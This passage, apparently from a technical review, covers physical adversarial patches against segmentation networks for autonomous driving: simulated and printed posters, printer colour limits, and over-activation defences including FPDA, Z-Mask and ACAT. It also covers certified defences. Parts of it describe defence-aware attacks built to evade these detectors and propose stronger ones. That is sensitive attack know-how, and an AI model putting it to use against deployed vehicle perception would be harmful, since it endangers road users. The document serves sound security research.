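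Its most useful feature is probably the option to render a scene without a patch. APRICOT, an earlier collection of photographs of real printed patches, contains no clean images, so an experimenter using it alone can't tell how much of the error the patch caused. The procedure doesn't specify what the attacker knows. The patches supplied with the published datasets come from attackers with full access to the network, so a low score on them is little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker without that access.

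### Rendered patches compared with real ones

Driving simulators use invented towns and digital decals instead of real streets and printed patches, so their results may not carry over to the real world. One check is to photograph a real patch and render the same patch from the same viewpoints. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, did this for image classifiers but not for segmentation networks. They photographed seven objects, such as a stop sign and a book, from many angles and built a 3D model of each scene from the photographs. They then added an adversarial patch to the 3D model, stuck a printed copy on the real object, and compared the two from matching camera positions. As a third condition, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it in. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

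| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Rendered in the 3D model | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, below 15° | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 m or more, below 15° | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20% | 35% | 8% |
| All views | 45% | 46% | 52% |

For close views from the side, pasting predicts 60% success for a patch that almost never works. A car passing a billboard also sees it from the side, so this is a good reason to distrust pasted results for roadside surfaces.

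Yuan and Zhang also used their method on 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, with patches meant to hide traffic signs from object detectors. Moving the camera one way from the position used for optimisation could weaken the attack much more than moving it the other way, because a car sees a roadside sign from only one side. This fits the uneven results at the three CARLA sites and suggests that a patch needs testing at several places, along the whole approach to each, before anyone calls a network vulnerable or safe.

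In further tests on classifiers, patches made without EOT again failed almost everywhere except near the original viewpoint. Nearly all the benefit of EOT came from varying angle, size and position during optimisation, while adding blur, noise and compression hardly helped. The Cityscapes experiments varied angle, size and position only narrowly, which probably limited how well those patches could work on a billboard.

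The overall results for rendered and real patches are close, 46% against 45%, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Rendering overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 percentage points from 3 metres on, but slightly underestimates it at closer range. Yuan and Zhang think the overestimate occurs because the object fills fewer pixels at those distances, so flaws in the 3D model matter more. A billboard is much larger than a book, so it would fill that few pixels only from much further away. If the same holds for CARLA, its results for distant billboards are the most likely to overstate how strong a patch would be on a street.

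## Tests with printed patches

After their simulator tests, Nesti and colleagues printed a patch and tried it on a street in Pisa. Unlike a digital decal, a printed patch has to work even though the printer can't reproduce every colour, the camera blurs fine detail, and the experimenter can't control the light.

### The Pisa poster

The team collected 1,000 images by driving around the city with an action camera on the dashboard. They used these images to optimise an EOT patch for 200 epochs against ICNet with its original Cityscapes weights. They chose ICNet because its segmentation of the unlabelled images looked accurate. They then printed the patch as a one-by-two-metre poster, along with a random patch of the same size as a control.

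The optimised poster changed ICNet's output over a sizeable area around it and the random one did not, so the damage came from the pattern. Labels far from the poster stayed the same, and the effect weakened as the poster got farther from the camera.

Rossolini and colleagues later put numbers on the effect. They couldn't use mIoU because they had no correct labels, and they also considered it a poor measure for single images. Instead, they took frames from a drive towards the poster, painted the poster white in a copy of each frame, and ran ICNet on both versions. Their score is

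effect = 1 − (1/M) · Σ [SS_i(x) = SS_i(x_white)],

where M is the number of pixels outside the poster, SS_i is the label of pixel i, and the bracket equals 1 if the two versions give that pixel the same label and 0 if they don't. The score is therefore the share of pixels outside the poster whose label changes when the poster turns white. Both versions have the same light, traffic and camera position, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

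In the earlier frames, when the car was further away, the score stayed below 0.15, which isn't necessarily small. On a Cityscapes-sized image with a poster filling 150 by 300 pixels, a score of 0.15 would mean about 308,000 changed labels, nearly seven times the number of pixels in the poster. Like mIoU, the score doesn't measure how dangerous the changes are.

The score is also weak because it counts changed labels rather than errors, and ICNet may mislabel the white version too, since a blank white board is also unusual on a street. The paper gives scores only for the optimised poster. Painting an ordinary poster white might also change some labels, so the random poster's score is needed as a baseline. Without it, the two posters can be compared only through pictures.

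The test used one network, one attack method and a short sequence of frames, with no control over the weather. Nesti and colleagues call it an illustrative evaluation, which seems right. They needed a street corner where ICNet worked well and traffic was light, and printing at high resolution on a large rigid surface was expensive. Testing on ICNet may also have understated the poster's danger to a network like BiSeNet, where errors spread further from the patch.

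The team knew ICNet's weights, which an outsider attacking a commercial car probably would not. The test shows that a printed patch can change a real-time network's output on a real street, but not how often this would happen.

### How close the car must be

Part of the weakening with distance is simple geometry. Seen face-on, a poster of width L at distance d spans

f · L / d

pixels, where f is again the focal length. Suppose f is 2,260 pixels and the image is 2,048 pixels wide, which gives a view about 49 degrees across. A 2-metre poster then spans 600 pixels, the width of the largest patch in the Cityscapes tests, only at about 7.5 metres. At 30 metres it spans 150. The table compares this camera with CARLA's default one, which has a focal length of 1,024 pixels.

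| Width of poster in image | Share of image | Distance, f = 2,260 | Distance, f = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 pixels | 8.6% | 7.5 m | 3.4 m |
| 400 pixels | 3.8% | 11.3 m | 5.1 m |
| 300 pixels | 2.1% | 15.1 m | 6.8 m |
| 150 pixels | 0.5% | 30.1 m | 13.7 m |

The Pisa camera was different from both. It was an action camera, which usually has a wide view, so its distances were probably closer to those in the right-hand column.

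A car travelling at 50 km/h goes from 30 metres to 7.5 metres from the poster in 1.6 seconds and passes it about half a second later. The poster therefore appears at the sizes used in the Cityscapes tests only briefly, and it appears much smaller for most of the approach.

A poster beside the road may never span 600 pixels. If the centre of a 2-metre-wide poster is 4 metres to the side of the camera's axis, its outer edge is 5 metres to the side. When that edge reaches the border of the image, 5 metres span half the image's width, or 1,024 pixels, so the poster spans about 410 pixels at any focal length. The whole poster could be in view at 600 pixels only if its centre were at most 2.4 metres from the axis. Its inner edge would then be 1.4 metres from the axis, at about the edge of the car's own lane.

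A bigger surface helps the attacker. The simulated billboards were 7.5 metres wide and had 14 times the area of the Pisa poster. With the longer focal length, one would span 600 pixels from 28 metres away. The Pisa result is therefore better evidence about posters than about full-size billboards, which the team did not print.

### A cylinder that reads as a cube

Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, also attacked a segmentation network with a printed patch, but in a much simpler setting. They trained a small network on 23,400 computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, each 320 by 240 pixels. The network labels every pixel as one of the three shapes or as background. They then ran it on photographs of real objects without further training. The output was noisy, with many small false objects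 in the background, but the network still recognised the shapes of the real objects.

The researchers generated new images of one fixed arrangement of objects, varying the viewing angle, distance and light, and optimised a single patch to make the network label a cylinder as a cube in all of them. They also added a little noise, shifted the patch slightly, and averaged its pixels over 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, so the optimisation couldn't rely on detail one pixel wide. When they printed the patch and attached it to a real cylinder, the network labelled the cylinder as a cube.

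This is useful evidence because the patch went from simulation to print without any optimisation on real photographs. A patch for a scene-specific attack on a real billboard would have to do the same. However, the paper shows only one photograph of the printed patch and gives no success rate. It also doesn't report a test with an unoptimised print, which matters because any rectangle stuck on a curved surface might make a cylinder look more like a cube.

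The experiment also differs greatly from a real street scene. The patch sits on the object it is meant to disguise, so it doesn't have to change labels far away. The network has four classes instead of 19, and it was trained without any real photographs, which may have made it easier to fool. Kontár and Horváth say a more thorough study with more complex examples is needed.

Their attacks on Cityscapes images were purely digital. In one, a patch of just 2 by 2 pixels on the lamp of a parked car changed the labels of 7,461 pixels. They conclude from these results that patch attacks on segmentation are feasible in practice, but a patch that small is poor evidence for that. For a camera with a focal length of 2,260 pixels, it would be a sticker less than 2 centimetres wide on a car 20 metres away. The sticker's four colours would reach the network intact only if they lined up exactly with the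 camera's pixels.

### Colours the printer can't reproduce

The Pisa patch was not restricted to colours that its printer could reproduce exactly. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much one printer's colours differed from those requested. They were designing roof decals to hide vehicles from models that segment or detect them in drone images.

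They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each printed colour with the digital original. The median difference was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale on which 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice. The printed colours were about 46% less saturated on average.

To test whether limiting a patch to these duller colours weakens it, the researchers optimised one patch with an evenly spaced set of digital colours and another with only the measured printable ones. The other 17 recorded settings were identical, and they ran each version three times. They placed the patches on vehicles in simulated aerial images and counted an attack as successful if the model found the vehicle in the clean image but missed it with the patch in place. The table shows results for four of the models, along with those for an unoptimised patch of the same size.

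| Model | Task | Unoptimised decal | Digital colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, prompted with "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The printable patch was clearly stronger than the unrestricted one on three of six ordinary segmentation models, with no clear difference on the other three. It was weaker on CLIPSeg and on two of the four detectors. The optimiser can therefore often find an equally strong pattern that the printer can reproduce.

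Shrestha and colleagues couldn't explain why the printable colours sometimes did better. Their tests ruled out both the lower saturation and the smaller number of colours. They also made three random palettes that matched the printable one in number of colours and lightness, and roughly in saturation. Patches made from these palettes succeeded 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time against SegFormer-B0, so the particular hues seem to matter a good deal.

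An attacker still has to account for the printer, because a patch optimised with unprintable colours will change when printed. The comparison doesn't measure how much this would weaken the patch. The Pisa poster may have lost some of its effect this way. Measuring the printer's colours first, which takes little more than a colour chart and a scanner, would have avoided any such loss.

The same study suggests that having to work on many images may limit a poster more than printing does. On 24 images, the team compared patches optimised for a single image with universal ones, each with and without the printing constraints. These constraints limited colour, fine detail and sharp transitions, and kept the patch close to a reference design. The table gives the share of vehicle pixels outside the decal that SegFormer-B0 stopped labelling as vehicle.

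| Patch | With printing constraints | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the image shown | 26.2% | 47.0% |
| Universal | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The constraints cut the damage outside the decal roughly in half, but making the patch universal cut it to about a seventh or less. The damage from single-image patches is an upper limit, because the team tested each patch on the image it was made for, with no change of view. Still, these results fit what happened in Pisa, where the damage stayed near the poster, perhaps partly because Nesti and colleagues had to find one pattern that worked across 1,000 street images.

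### Detail lost with distance

As in the simulator, a patch loses detail once its pixels appear smaller than the camera's. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many patch pixels fit across one image pixel as

ρ = R · g / s,

where the patch has R pixels across a width of s metres, and each image pixel covers g metres of the surface. For a 2-metre poster with 400 pixels across and a focal length of 2,260 pixels, ρ is 1 at 11.3 metres. At 30 metres it is about 2.7, so each camera pixel mixes about seven patch pixels. If the attack depends on sharp contrasts between neighbouring patch pixels, most of that contrast disappears.

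Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to make patches that survive this mixing. Their task was to hide people from YOLOv2, a detector that draws boxes around objects, so their results don't directly apply to segmentation. They build the patch from superpixels, which are irregular regions of a single flat colour. During optimisation, an algorithm called SLIC assigns each patch pixel to the cluster with the smallest value of

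D = √(ω · D_s² + D_c²),

where D_s is the distance in position, D_c is the difference in colour, and ω sets how much position counts. Every pixel then takes the average colour of its cluster. When the gradient passes back through this step, each pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster, so the whole region changes colour together. The clusters can also change shape as the optimisation continues. Nesti and colleagues' smoothness penalty discourages sharp edges everywhere, while superpixels allow them between regions, where they are more likely to survive at a distance.

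On digital images of people, YOLOv2's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, was 92 with a random patch and 25 with an older adversarial patch. Two superpixel patches lowered it to 22 and 16. Coarser patches, with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, did not work well.

The team showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away. The superpixel patches usually hid the cut-outs better than the older patch did. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance, though the effect varied erratically. Using a screen let the team swap patches without moving anything, which made the comparison fairer, but the tests provide no evidence of how the patches perform when printed. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors they had not optimised the patches against, and considered the results too poor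 to report.

Shrestha and colleagues found the same loss of effectiveness with distance in simulated aerial tests on a segmentation model. Seen from almost directly above, their printable decal fooled SegFormer-B0 in 69% of cases at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. An unoptimised decal had almost no effect at any altitude, so the drop comes from the optimised pattern losing its effect. Across all altitudes, the success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

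### Printed decals on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. A scale model appears the same size in an image as the real vehicle if the camera's distance is reduced by the same factor. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair showing the decal and the other taken without it, and 21 pairs matched the altitudes in the simulation. They tested these photographs on RetinaNet, which is a detector, not a segmentation model.

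The decal failed in all 21 pairs. If each pair is an independent trial, the highest success rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

The simulated success rate from almost directly above was 0.121, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the decal. The true limit is probably higher, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting each position as a single trial would raise the limit to 0.35. The decal's one success came in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range, and the Pisa poster also worked best close up.

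## Defences tested by experiment

A defence can warn that a patch is in view, remove the patch from the image, or make the network itself harder to fool. The group that made the Pisa poster has built defences that do the first two for real-time segmentation models. They all check for over-activation, the abnormally high internal values that strong patches tend to produce.

### Why strong patches cause over-activation

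Each feature in a convolutional layer comes from a weighted sum of the values in the layer below. The attacker has to keep the patch's colours between 0 and 1, but the features aren't limited to that range. For example, a filter might have 27 weights (a 3 by 3 window in three colours), of which 14 are +0.1 and 13 are −0.1. The sum is 0.05 on plain grey, where every value is 0.5. It is 1.4, 28 times as much, on a window with a 1 under every positive weight and a 0 under every negative one. Street scenes rarely contain such a window, but an optimiser can find one if it raises the loss and repeat it across the patch.

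*LanCe* (2019) gave an early account of this, describing patches as meaningless patterns that produce abnormally strong activations. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) found that even a random patch strongly over-activates a network's early layers, but its high values don't carry through to the deeper layers, while those of an optimised patch do. The larger the deep over-activation, the more the patch damaged the output.

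This is an observed correlation, and the team left a formal explanation to future work. Nothing proves that a harmful patch must over-activate the network, so a defence that relies on over-activation needs testing against an attacker who tries to avoid causing it.

### Counting over-activated features

HyperNeuron, a detector that K. T. Co and three colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how many standard deviations each feature in one layer lies from its average on clean images. It combines the highest values into a score and raises an alarm if the score is high. This is slow on segmentation networks, which usually have far more features to check than classifiers do. Rossolini and colleagues found that it increased processing time per image by between 20% (on ICNet) and 50% (on BiSeNet).

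They designed the Fast Patch Detection Algorithm (FPDA) to do the same job more cheaply:

1. Read the value v(c, i, j) of every channel c at every location (i, j) in the chosen layer.
2. Keep only the largest absolute value at each location, C(i, j) = max over c of |v(c, i, j)|.
3. Normalise it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from clean images, Ĉ = (C − μ)/σ.
4. Discard every value that isn't above a threshold θ, the 99.9th percentile of the clean values.
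5. Add up the values that remain.
6. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a second threshold, ϱ.

Step 2 saves much of the computation. For a layer with 128 channels on a grid of 128 by 256 locations, it reduces 4.2 million values to 32,768. HyperNeuron also selects the high values again for each image, while FPDA uses a θ computed in advance. Over 8,000 runs, FPDA added only a small delay.

In the same example, about 33 locations exceed θ in an average clean image, because θ is the 99.9th percentile. A patch of 300 by 600 pixels covers about 2,800 locations. If a tenth of those exceed θ, that is more than eight times the usual 33.

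The team computed μ, σ and θ from 1,000 clean Cityscapes training images, and set ϱ using another 1,000 and patched copies of them. They applied the algorithm to the first layer where all the network's branches join, because a detector inside one branch might miss a patch that affects the output through another, and because this layer worked best in preliminary tests.

On BiSeNet, the scores of clean and patched validation images didn't overlap for any of the three patch sizes, so a well-chosen threshold ϱ could catch every patch without a false alarm. HyperNeuron also separated ordinary patches from clean images perfectly, so FPDA's advantage is speed. The clean images were normal street scenes, so the result doesn't measure how often a harmless but strange-looking billboard would cause a false alarm.

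### Patches made to avoid the alarm

An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise a patch to cause errors while keeping the activations low. Rossolini and colleagues tested this defence-aware attack by adding a second term to the patch's update:

∇L = β · ∇L_adv / ‖∇L_adv‖ − (1 − β) · ∇L_act / ‖∇L_act‖, with L_act = ‖Ĉ‖².

L_adv is the usual adversarial loss and L_act grows with the normalised activations. At β = 1 the attacker only tries to cause errors, and at β = 0 only tries to keep the activations low. (The paper's prose reverses the meaning of β, but the results fit the equation.)

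The team made patches for eleven values of β from 0 to 1. At low values, the detector couldn't reliably tell patched images from clean ones, but the patches did little more harm than random ones. As β rose, the patches did more damage and became easier to detect. The team then fixed the threshold ϱ at the best setting for the β = 0.8 patch on ICNet. At that setting, the detector flagged no clean images and caught only the patches with β of 0.8 or more.

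Patches with intermediate β values are the main concern. At β = 0.7, the attack gives damage more than twice the weight of concealment, and the alarm doesn't reliably detect the resulting patch. The group later trained its next defence on patches with β of at least 0.5, to exclude those with little effect, which suggests that intermediate patches can still do real harm. The later patches suppress activations in different layers, so the β values don't correspond exactly. Still, some patches probably cause appreciable errors without setting off the alarm at this threshold.

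A determined attacker could probably do better than the attack in this test. L_act penalises every activation in the layer, but FPDA counts only those above θ, so the attack loses some strength by lowering values that the detector ignores. Because the gradients are normalised, the penalty also keeps its full weight after the score has dropped safely below ϱ. An attack that applied the penalty only when the score was close to ϱ would constrain the optimiser less and so could cause more damage.

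### The alarm on a real street

Printed patches activate the network less strongly than digital ones, so for the Pisa poster the team lowered ϱ until 1% of the clean calibration images set off the alarm. That rate is high for a car, since at 30 frames per second it would average one false alarm about every three seconds, although in practice false alarms would probably cluster in particular scenes. A driving system could not brake for each one, but it might require several alarms in a row before reacting.

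As the car drove towards the poster, the detector flagged frames 22 and 24. When Rossolini and colleagues painted the poster white in those frames, the scores fell well below the threshold, so the poster's pattern had caused the alarms. The detector missed frame 18, even though the poster had visibly changed several areas of the output. It also missed the earlier frames, but Rossolini and colleagues consider those misses acceptable because the poster changed fewer labels in them.

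The alarm therefore came only when the car was close to the poster and had little time to react. The test was too short to establish a detection rate.

### From an alarm to a mask

Detecting a patch doesn't by itself give the car a usable segmentation. Z-Mask, which Rossolini and colleagues introduced in their paper on over-activation, locates the patch, sets its pixels to zero and reruns the network on the masked image, without changing the network's weights.

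Z-Mask starts by normalising the features of several layers with clean statistics, as FPDA does, but separately for each channel. It then has to tell a patch from scattered high values, so it averages the result z over smaller and smaller windows:

a_i = R(A_i(R(z))) · a_(i−1) / max|a_(i−1)|, with a_0 = 1,

where A_i averages over the i-th window and R resizes the map to a 150 by 300 grid. The first window covers 64 by 128 cells, or 8,192. A single high value keeps only 1/8,192 of its strength there. A patch of 300 by 600 pixels fills about 44 by 88 cells, so its high values keep nearly half of theirs. The large windows find the general area, and the smaller ones sharpen its outline.

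Z-Mask produces one heatmap per layer and merges them into a shallow map and a deep map. The shallow map shows the patch's outline precisely but also highlights harmless objects. The deep map is better at distinguishing adversarial regions but blurs their edges. Z-Mask therefore uses the deep map to select a region and the shallow map to trace its outline. The two thresholding steps that combine the maps have only eight trainable parameters, which the team fitted on images with patches in known positions. Z-Mask masks the resulting region only if its over-activation is high enough.

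The team compared Z-Mask with two other defences on the Cityscapes validation set. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses finely detailed parts of the image, on the assumption that patches look noisy. MaskNet is a second neural network, trained to produce a mask. The table gives mIoU outside the patch for random and optimised patches of 300 by 600 pixels.

| Network | Patch | No defence | Z-Mask | MaskNet | LGS |
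|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | None | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| ICNet | Random | 0.746 | 0.768 | 0.736 | 0.764 |
| ICNet | Optimised | 0.430 | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.528 |
| BiSeNet | None | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.622 | 0.685 |
| BiSeNet | Random | 0.653 | 0.650 | 0.569 | 0.668 |
| BiSeNet | Optimised | 0.220 | 0.621 | 0.535 | 0.320 |
| DDRNet | None | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.739 | 0.777 |
| DDRNet | Random | 0.761 | 0.731 | 0.710 | 0.769 |
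| DDRNet | Optimised | 0.532 | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.642 |

Z-Mask undoes most of the damage and barely lowers the score on clean images. With Z-Mask, ICNet scores as well with an optimised patch as it does undefended with a random patch. On the same comparison, BiSeNet scores 0.03 lower and DDRNet 0.07 lower. MaskNet restores almost as much on DDRNet, but it lowers the clean score by 0.04 there and by 0.07 on BiSeNet. LGS hardly affects clean scores but leaves much of the damage. One likely reason is that the attack's smoothness penalty removes much of the fine noise that LGS detects.

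Z-Mask also reacts to harmless patches. With a random patch, it lowers DDRNet's score from 0.761 to 0.731. The team included shallow layers in the deep map partly so that Z-Mask would detect unusual objects even when they aren't adversarial. Masking these objects could hide a real obstacle, such as an unusual vehicle, though it does little harm if the object is a strange advertisement.

For printed patches, the team showed that Z-Mask reduces the Pisa poster's effect on ICNet, but gave no segmentation scores. They ran their numerical test on object detectors, using the APRICOT photographs of printed patches. They measured how well each method separated these from 1,000 ordinary photographs from another dataset, COCO, using AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Z-Mask scored 0.986 and 0.987 on two detectors, HyperNeuron 0.975 and 0.980, and FPDA 0.960 and 0.953. Other differences between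 the two datasets may have made the task easier.

### Defence-aware attacks on Z-Mask

Every step of Z-Mask is differentiable up to the final cut-off, so an attacker can compute how each pixel of the patch affects the mask. Rossolini and colleagues used this to build two attacks. Adv-Mask tries to make the mask wrong, so that it misses the patch or covers other parts of the street, by minimising

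(1 − α) · (−L_BCE(M̃, M̄)) + α · L_adv.

L_BCE measures the difference between the predicted mask M̃ and the true mask M̄. Here, a low L_adv means more segmentation errors. Adv-Flag replaces the mask term with one that keeps the over-activation score below the alarm threshold. In both attacks, α sets how much weight the attacker puts on fooling the segmentation network.

The team tried values of α from 0 to 1. On DDRNet, neither attack lowered the defended score more than the ordinary patches did. Patches that escaped detection were also ineffective. ICNet gave similar results, but some values of α did more damage to MaskNet.

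This is better evidence than the FPDA test, because no range of α produced patches that were both hidden and harmful. The attacks may have been too weak, though. To save time, the team optimised these patches for 50 epochs instead of the usual 150, even though fooling two systems at once is harder than fooling one. Z-Mask's soft thresholds may also have given the optimiser little gradient to follow, since a steep threshold is almost flat away from its edge. A longer attack, or one that replaced the thresholds with a smoother approximation, would be a stronger test, especially if run by researchers who hadn't designed the defence.

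### Following a patch through video

Z-Mask has to run the network twice on every frame in which it detects a patch. A camera films the same billboard in many consecutive frames, so most of this work is repetition. *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2023) introduces Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing (ACAT), which uses information from one frame to mask the patch in the next.

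When Z-Mask first finds a patch, ACAT compares each channel's average activation inside the mask with its average outside. It sets negative differences to zero and scales the rest to between 0 and 1. For example, if three channels average 9, 3 and 2 inside the mask and 1, 3 and 4 outside, the differences are 8, 0 and −2, and the weights become 1, 0 and 0. These weights, σ, describe which channels the patch relies on. For the next frame, ACAT computes the heatmap

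H = Σ σ_c² · h_c,

where h_c is the activation of channel c in an early layer. It masks the locations where H exceeds a threshold and lets the network continue from there, so the frame needs only one pass. ACAT then updates the weights and the threshold. Once the mask becomes very small, because the patch is far away or out of view, Z-Mask takes over again.

To test this on video, the team pasted moving patches into three Cityscapes sequences. The patches had β values of 0.6 and 0.8, and the optimisation had partly suppressed their activations. The team measured the overlap between the predicted and true masks, where 1 is perfect. Z-Mask scored between 0.66 and 0.75. ACAT scored 0.92 on BiSeNet and 0.86 on DDRNet when it started from the true mask, and it also beat Z-Mask when it started from Z-Mask's output. Without the channel weights, the overlap was at most 0.16 on BiSeNet and almost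 zero on DDRNet.

These videos had no ground-truth segmentation labels, so the overlap measures only how well ACAT finds the patch. To measure segmentation accuracy, the team used nine billboard scenes from CARLA-GEAR. The table gives the average change in mIoU, in percentage points, from the same scenes without a patch.

| Defence | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.1 | −3.2 |
| LGS | −5.4 | −3.3 |
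| Z-Mask | −3.9 | −2.7 |
| ACAT, starting from Z-Mask's mask | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| ACAT, starting from the true mask | −2.0 | −0.7 |

Z-Mask is much less effective here than on Cityscapes. On DDRNet, its average gain comes mostly from one scene, where it cuts the loss from 12.7 points to 3.6. In four of the nine scenes, the score is lower with Z-Mask than with no defence. When ACAT starts from Z-Mask's mask, it does worse than Z-Mask in 5 of the 18 combinations of scene and network, although Rossolini and colleagues say that ACAT consistently outperforms the other methods. They attribute the worst cases to inaccurate starting masks, and ACAT's better results with the true mask support this explanation.

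The test has two limitations. The images weren't consecutive video frames, so ACAT ran without its updates. The networks also performed poorly in these scenes with no patch in view, scoring only 21% to 37%.

The defences differ widely in how much they reduce performance on clean images and in the time they take. The table combines the clean-image scores from the Z-Mask study with the timing results from the FPDA and ACAT studies.

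| Defence | Output | Loss of mIoU on clean Cityscapes images | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNeuron | Alarm | None, since it leaves the labels alone | 20% to 50% |
| FPDA | Alarm | None, since it leaves the labels alone | Small |
| LGS | Filtered image | 0.001 to 0.003 | Similar to ACAT |
| MaskNet | Mask | 0.002 to 0.065 | A second network on every frame |
| Z-Mask | Alarm and mask | 0 to 0.003 | Small without a patch, about 100% with one |
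| ACAT | Mask | Same as Z-Mask until the first alarm | About half Z-Mask's total time once it is tracking |

The β = 0.6 and β = 0.8 patches test ACAT against weaker activations, but they aren't optimised against ACAT. While ACAT tracks one patch, Z-Mask doesn't run, so the defence doesn't search for other patches that rely on different channels. An attacker with two billboards could use the first to start the tracking and design the second to over-activate other channels. This may be difficult, because patches made for the same network might all rely on similar channels. The published tests used one patch at a time, so they didn't cover this attack.

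### Training the network to resist patches

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training set. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this on image classifiers in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. Training against faint perturbations of the whole image gave limited protection against three well-known physical attacks. Classifiers trained instead on images containing a small adversarial rectangle were highly robust to the same attacks.

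Adversarial training should in principle work for segmentation, and it adds no computation while the car is driving. It does slow training, because each batch of images needs a new attack. If an attack takes 10 gradient steps, training takes roughly 11 times as long. Segmentation is harder to protect than classification, because the labels right next to the patch have to stay correct too. Rossolini and colleagues object that adversarial training gives no warning when a patch is present. A warning matters less if the network's labels stay correct, but without one the car could not detect when they were wrong.

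### Other signs of an attack

Uncertainty-based detection uses the network's output instead of its internal features. For each pixel, the detector can calculate the entropy of the class probabilities, as *OmniPatch* does when it chooses where to put a patch. Unusually high entropy over a large area would suggest that something is wrong. This takes little extra computation, because the network has already computed the probabilities. But it would miss a patch that makes the network assign high probability to the wrong class, and an attacker who knows about the defence could add a loss term that rewards low entropy. Distant objects and the boundaries between classes also tend to be uncertain on clean images, so the alarm threshold would have to allow for them.

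A defence can also learn what patches look like, but then it may fail on unfamiliar ones. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compared several defences for object detectors in CARLA. Two of them, SAC and PZ, use a network trained to find the patch's pixels. They removed noisy patches perfectly but missed a mosaic-like patch that blended into its surroundings. SAC also tended to cover too much of the image, which made detection harder. MaskNet learns its masks from examples too, so it might also miss unfamiliar patches. Z-Mask doesn't depend directly on a patch's appearance, so it might still detect the mosaic if the patch over-activates the network.

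*PhySense* checks whether the perceived scene makes sense. It builds a graph of the objects around the car and their relationships over time, then uses a statistical model called a conditional random field to look for inconsistencies. Parts of the computation run in parallel to meet the car's time limits. Its developers tested it on datasets and in real driving, and report that it resisted adaptive attacks. Such a check might reject a sidewalk that suddenly appears across a traffic lane. It would have more trouble with a nearest-neighbour attack on a pedestrian, although the pedestrian's sudden disappearance between frames could still reveal the attack.

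## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple attacks with full access to the network easily broke most defences that clean up the input image. They then built the first certified defence against patches, meaning one with a proof that covers every pattern an attacker could use, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Their method and most later ones protect image classifiers. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing, to their knowledge the first certified defence against patches for segmentation models.

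### What the certificate covers

Yatsura and colleagues assume that the attacker replaces one rectangle of H′ by W′ pixels, anywhere in the image, with any colours. A(x, p, l) is the image x after the attacker pastes the colours p at location l. A certificate applies to one image and one maximum patch size, and some pixels may have it while others don't. For pixel (i, j), certified recovery means that the defended output h satisfies

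h(A(x, p, l))_ij = h(x)_ij for every p and l,

so no patch of that size can change the pixel's label. Certified detection is weaker. A patch may change the label, but the proof guarantees an alarm at that pixel if it does.

Neither kind guarantees that the label is right. If the network mistakes a stretch of road for sidewalk on the clean image, the certificate may guarantee only that it makes the same mistake under attack.

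### Recovery by majority vote

For recovery, the method divides the image into blocks the size of the patch and makes K copies of the image. Each block stays visible in exactly one copy, and a mask hides it in the others. An inpainting network called ZITS fills the hidden areas with a plausible guess, and the segmentation network labels each completed copy. Each pixel gets the label it received in the most copies. The method works with any segmentation network, without retraining.

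The layout that worked best has five copies, and its blocks join into full-height columns as wide as the patch. On a Cityscapes-sized image, a patch covering 0.5% of the image, with the proportions of the Pisa poster, would be about 145 pixels wide, which gives 15 columns, three of them visible in each copy. A patch no wider than a column can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it is visible in at most two copies. The mask hides the whole patch in the other three, so those copies and their labels are the same as they would be without it. Yatsura and colleagues write T for the largest number of copies that one patch can affect, so here T = 2.

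Another layout has seven copies and uses separate blocks instead of columns. A patch can overlap up to four blocks where their corners meet. Two of any such four blocks are visible in the same copy, so T = 3.

Take one pixel in the seven-copy layout, and suppose that all seven copies label it road on the clean image. The proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the patch affects three copies and turns all three votes to sidewalk. Road still wins by four votes to three. In general, a unanimous vote is safe if

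K ≥ 2T + 1,

because at least K − T votes stay the same, and K − T is then at least T + 1.

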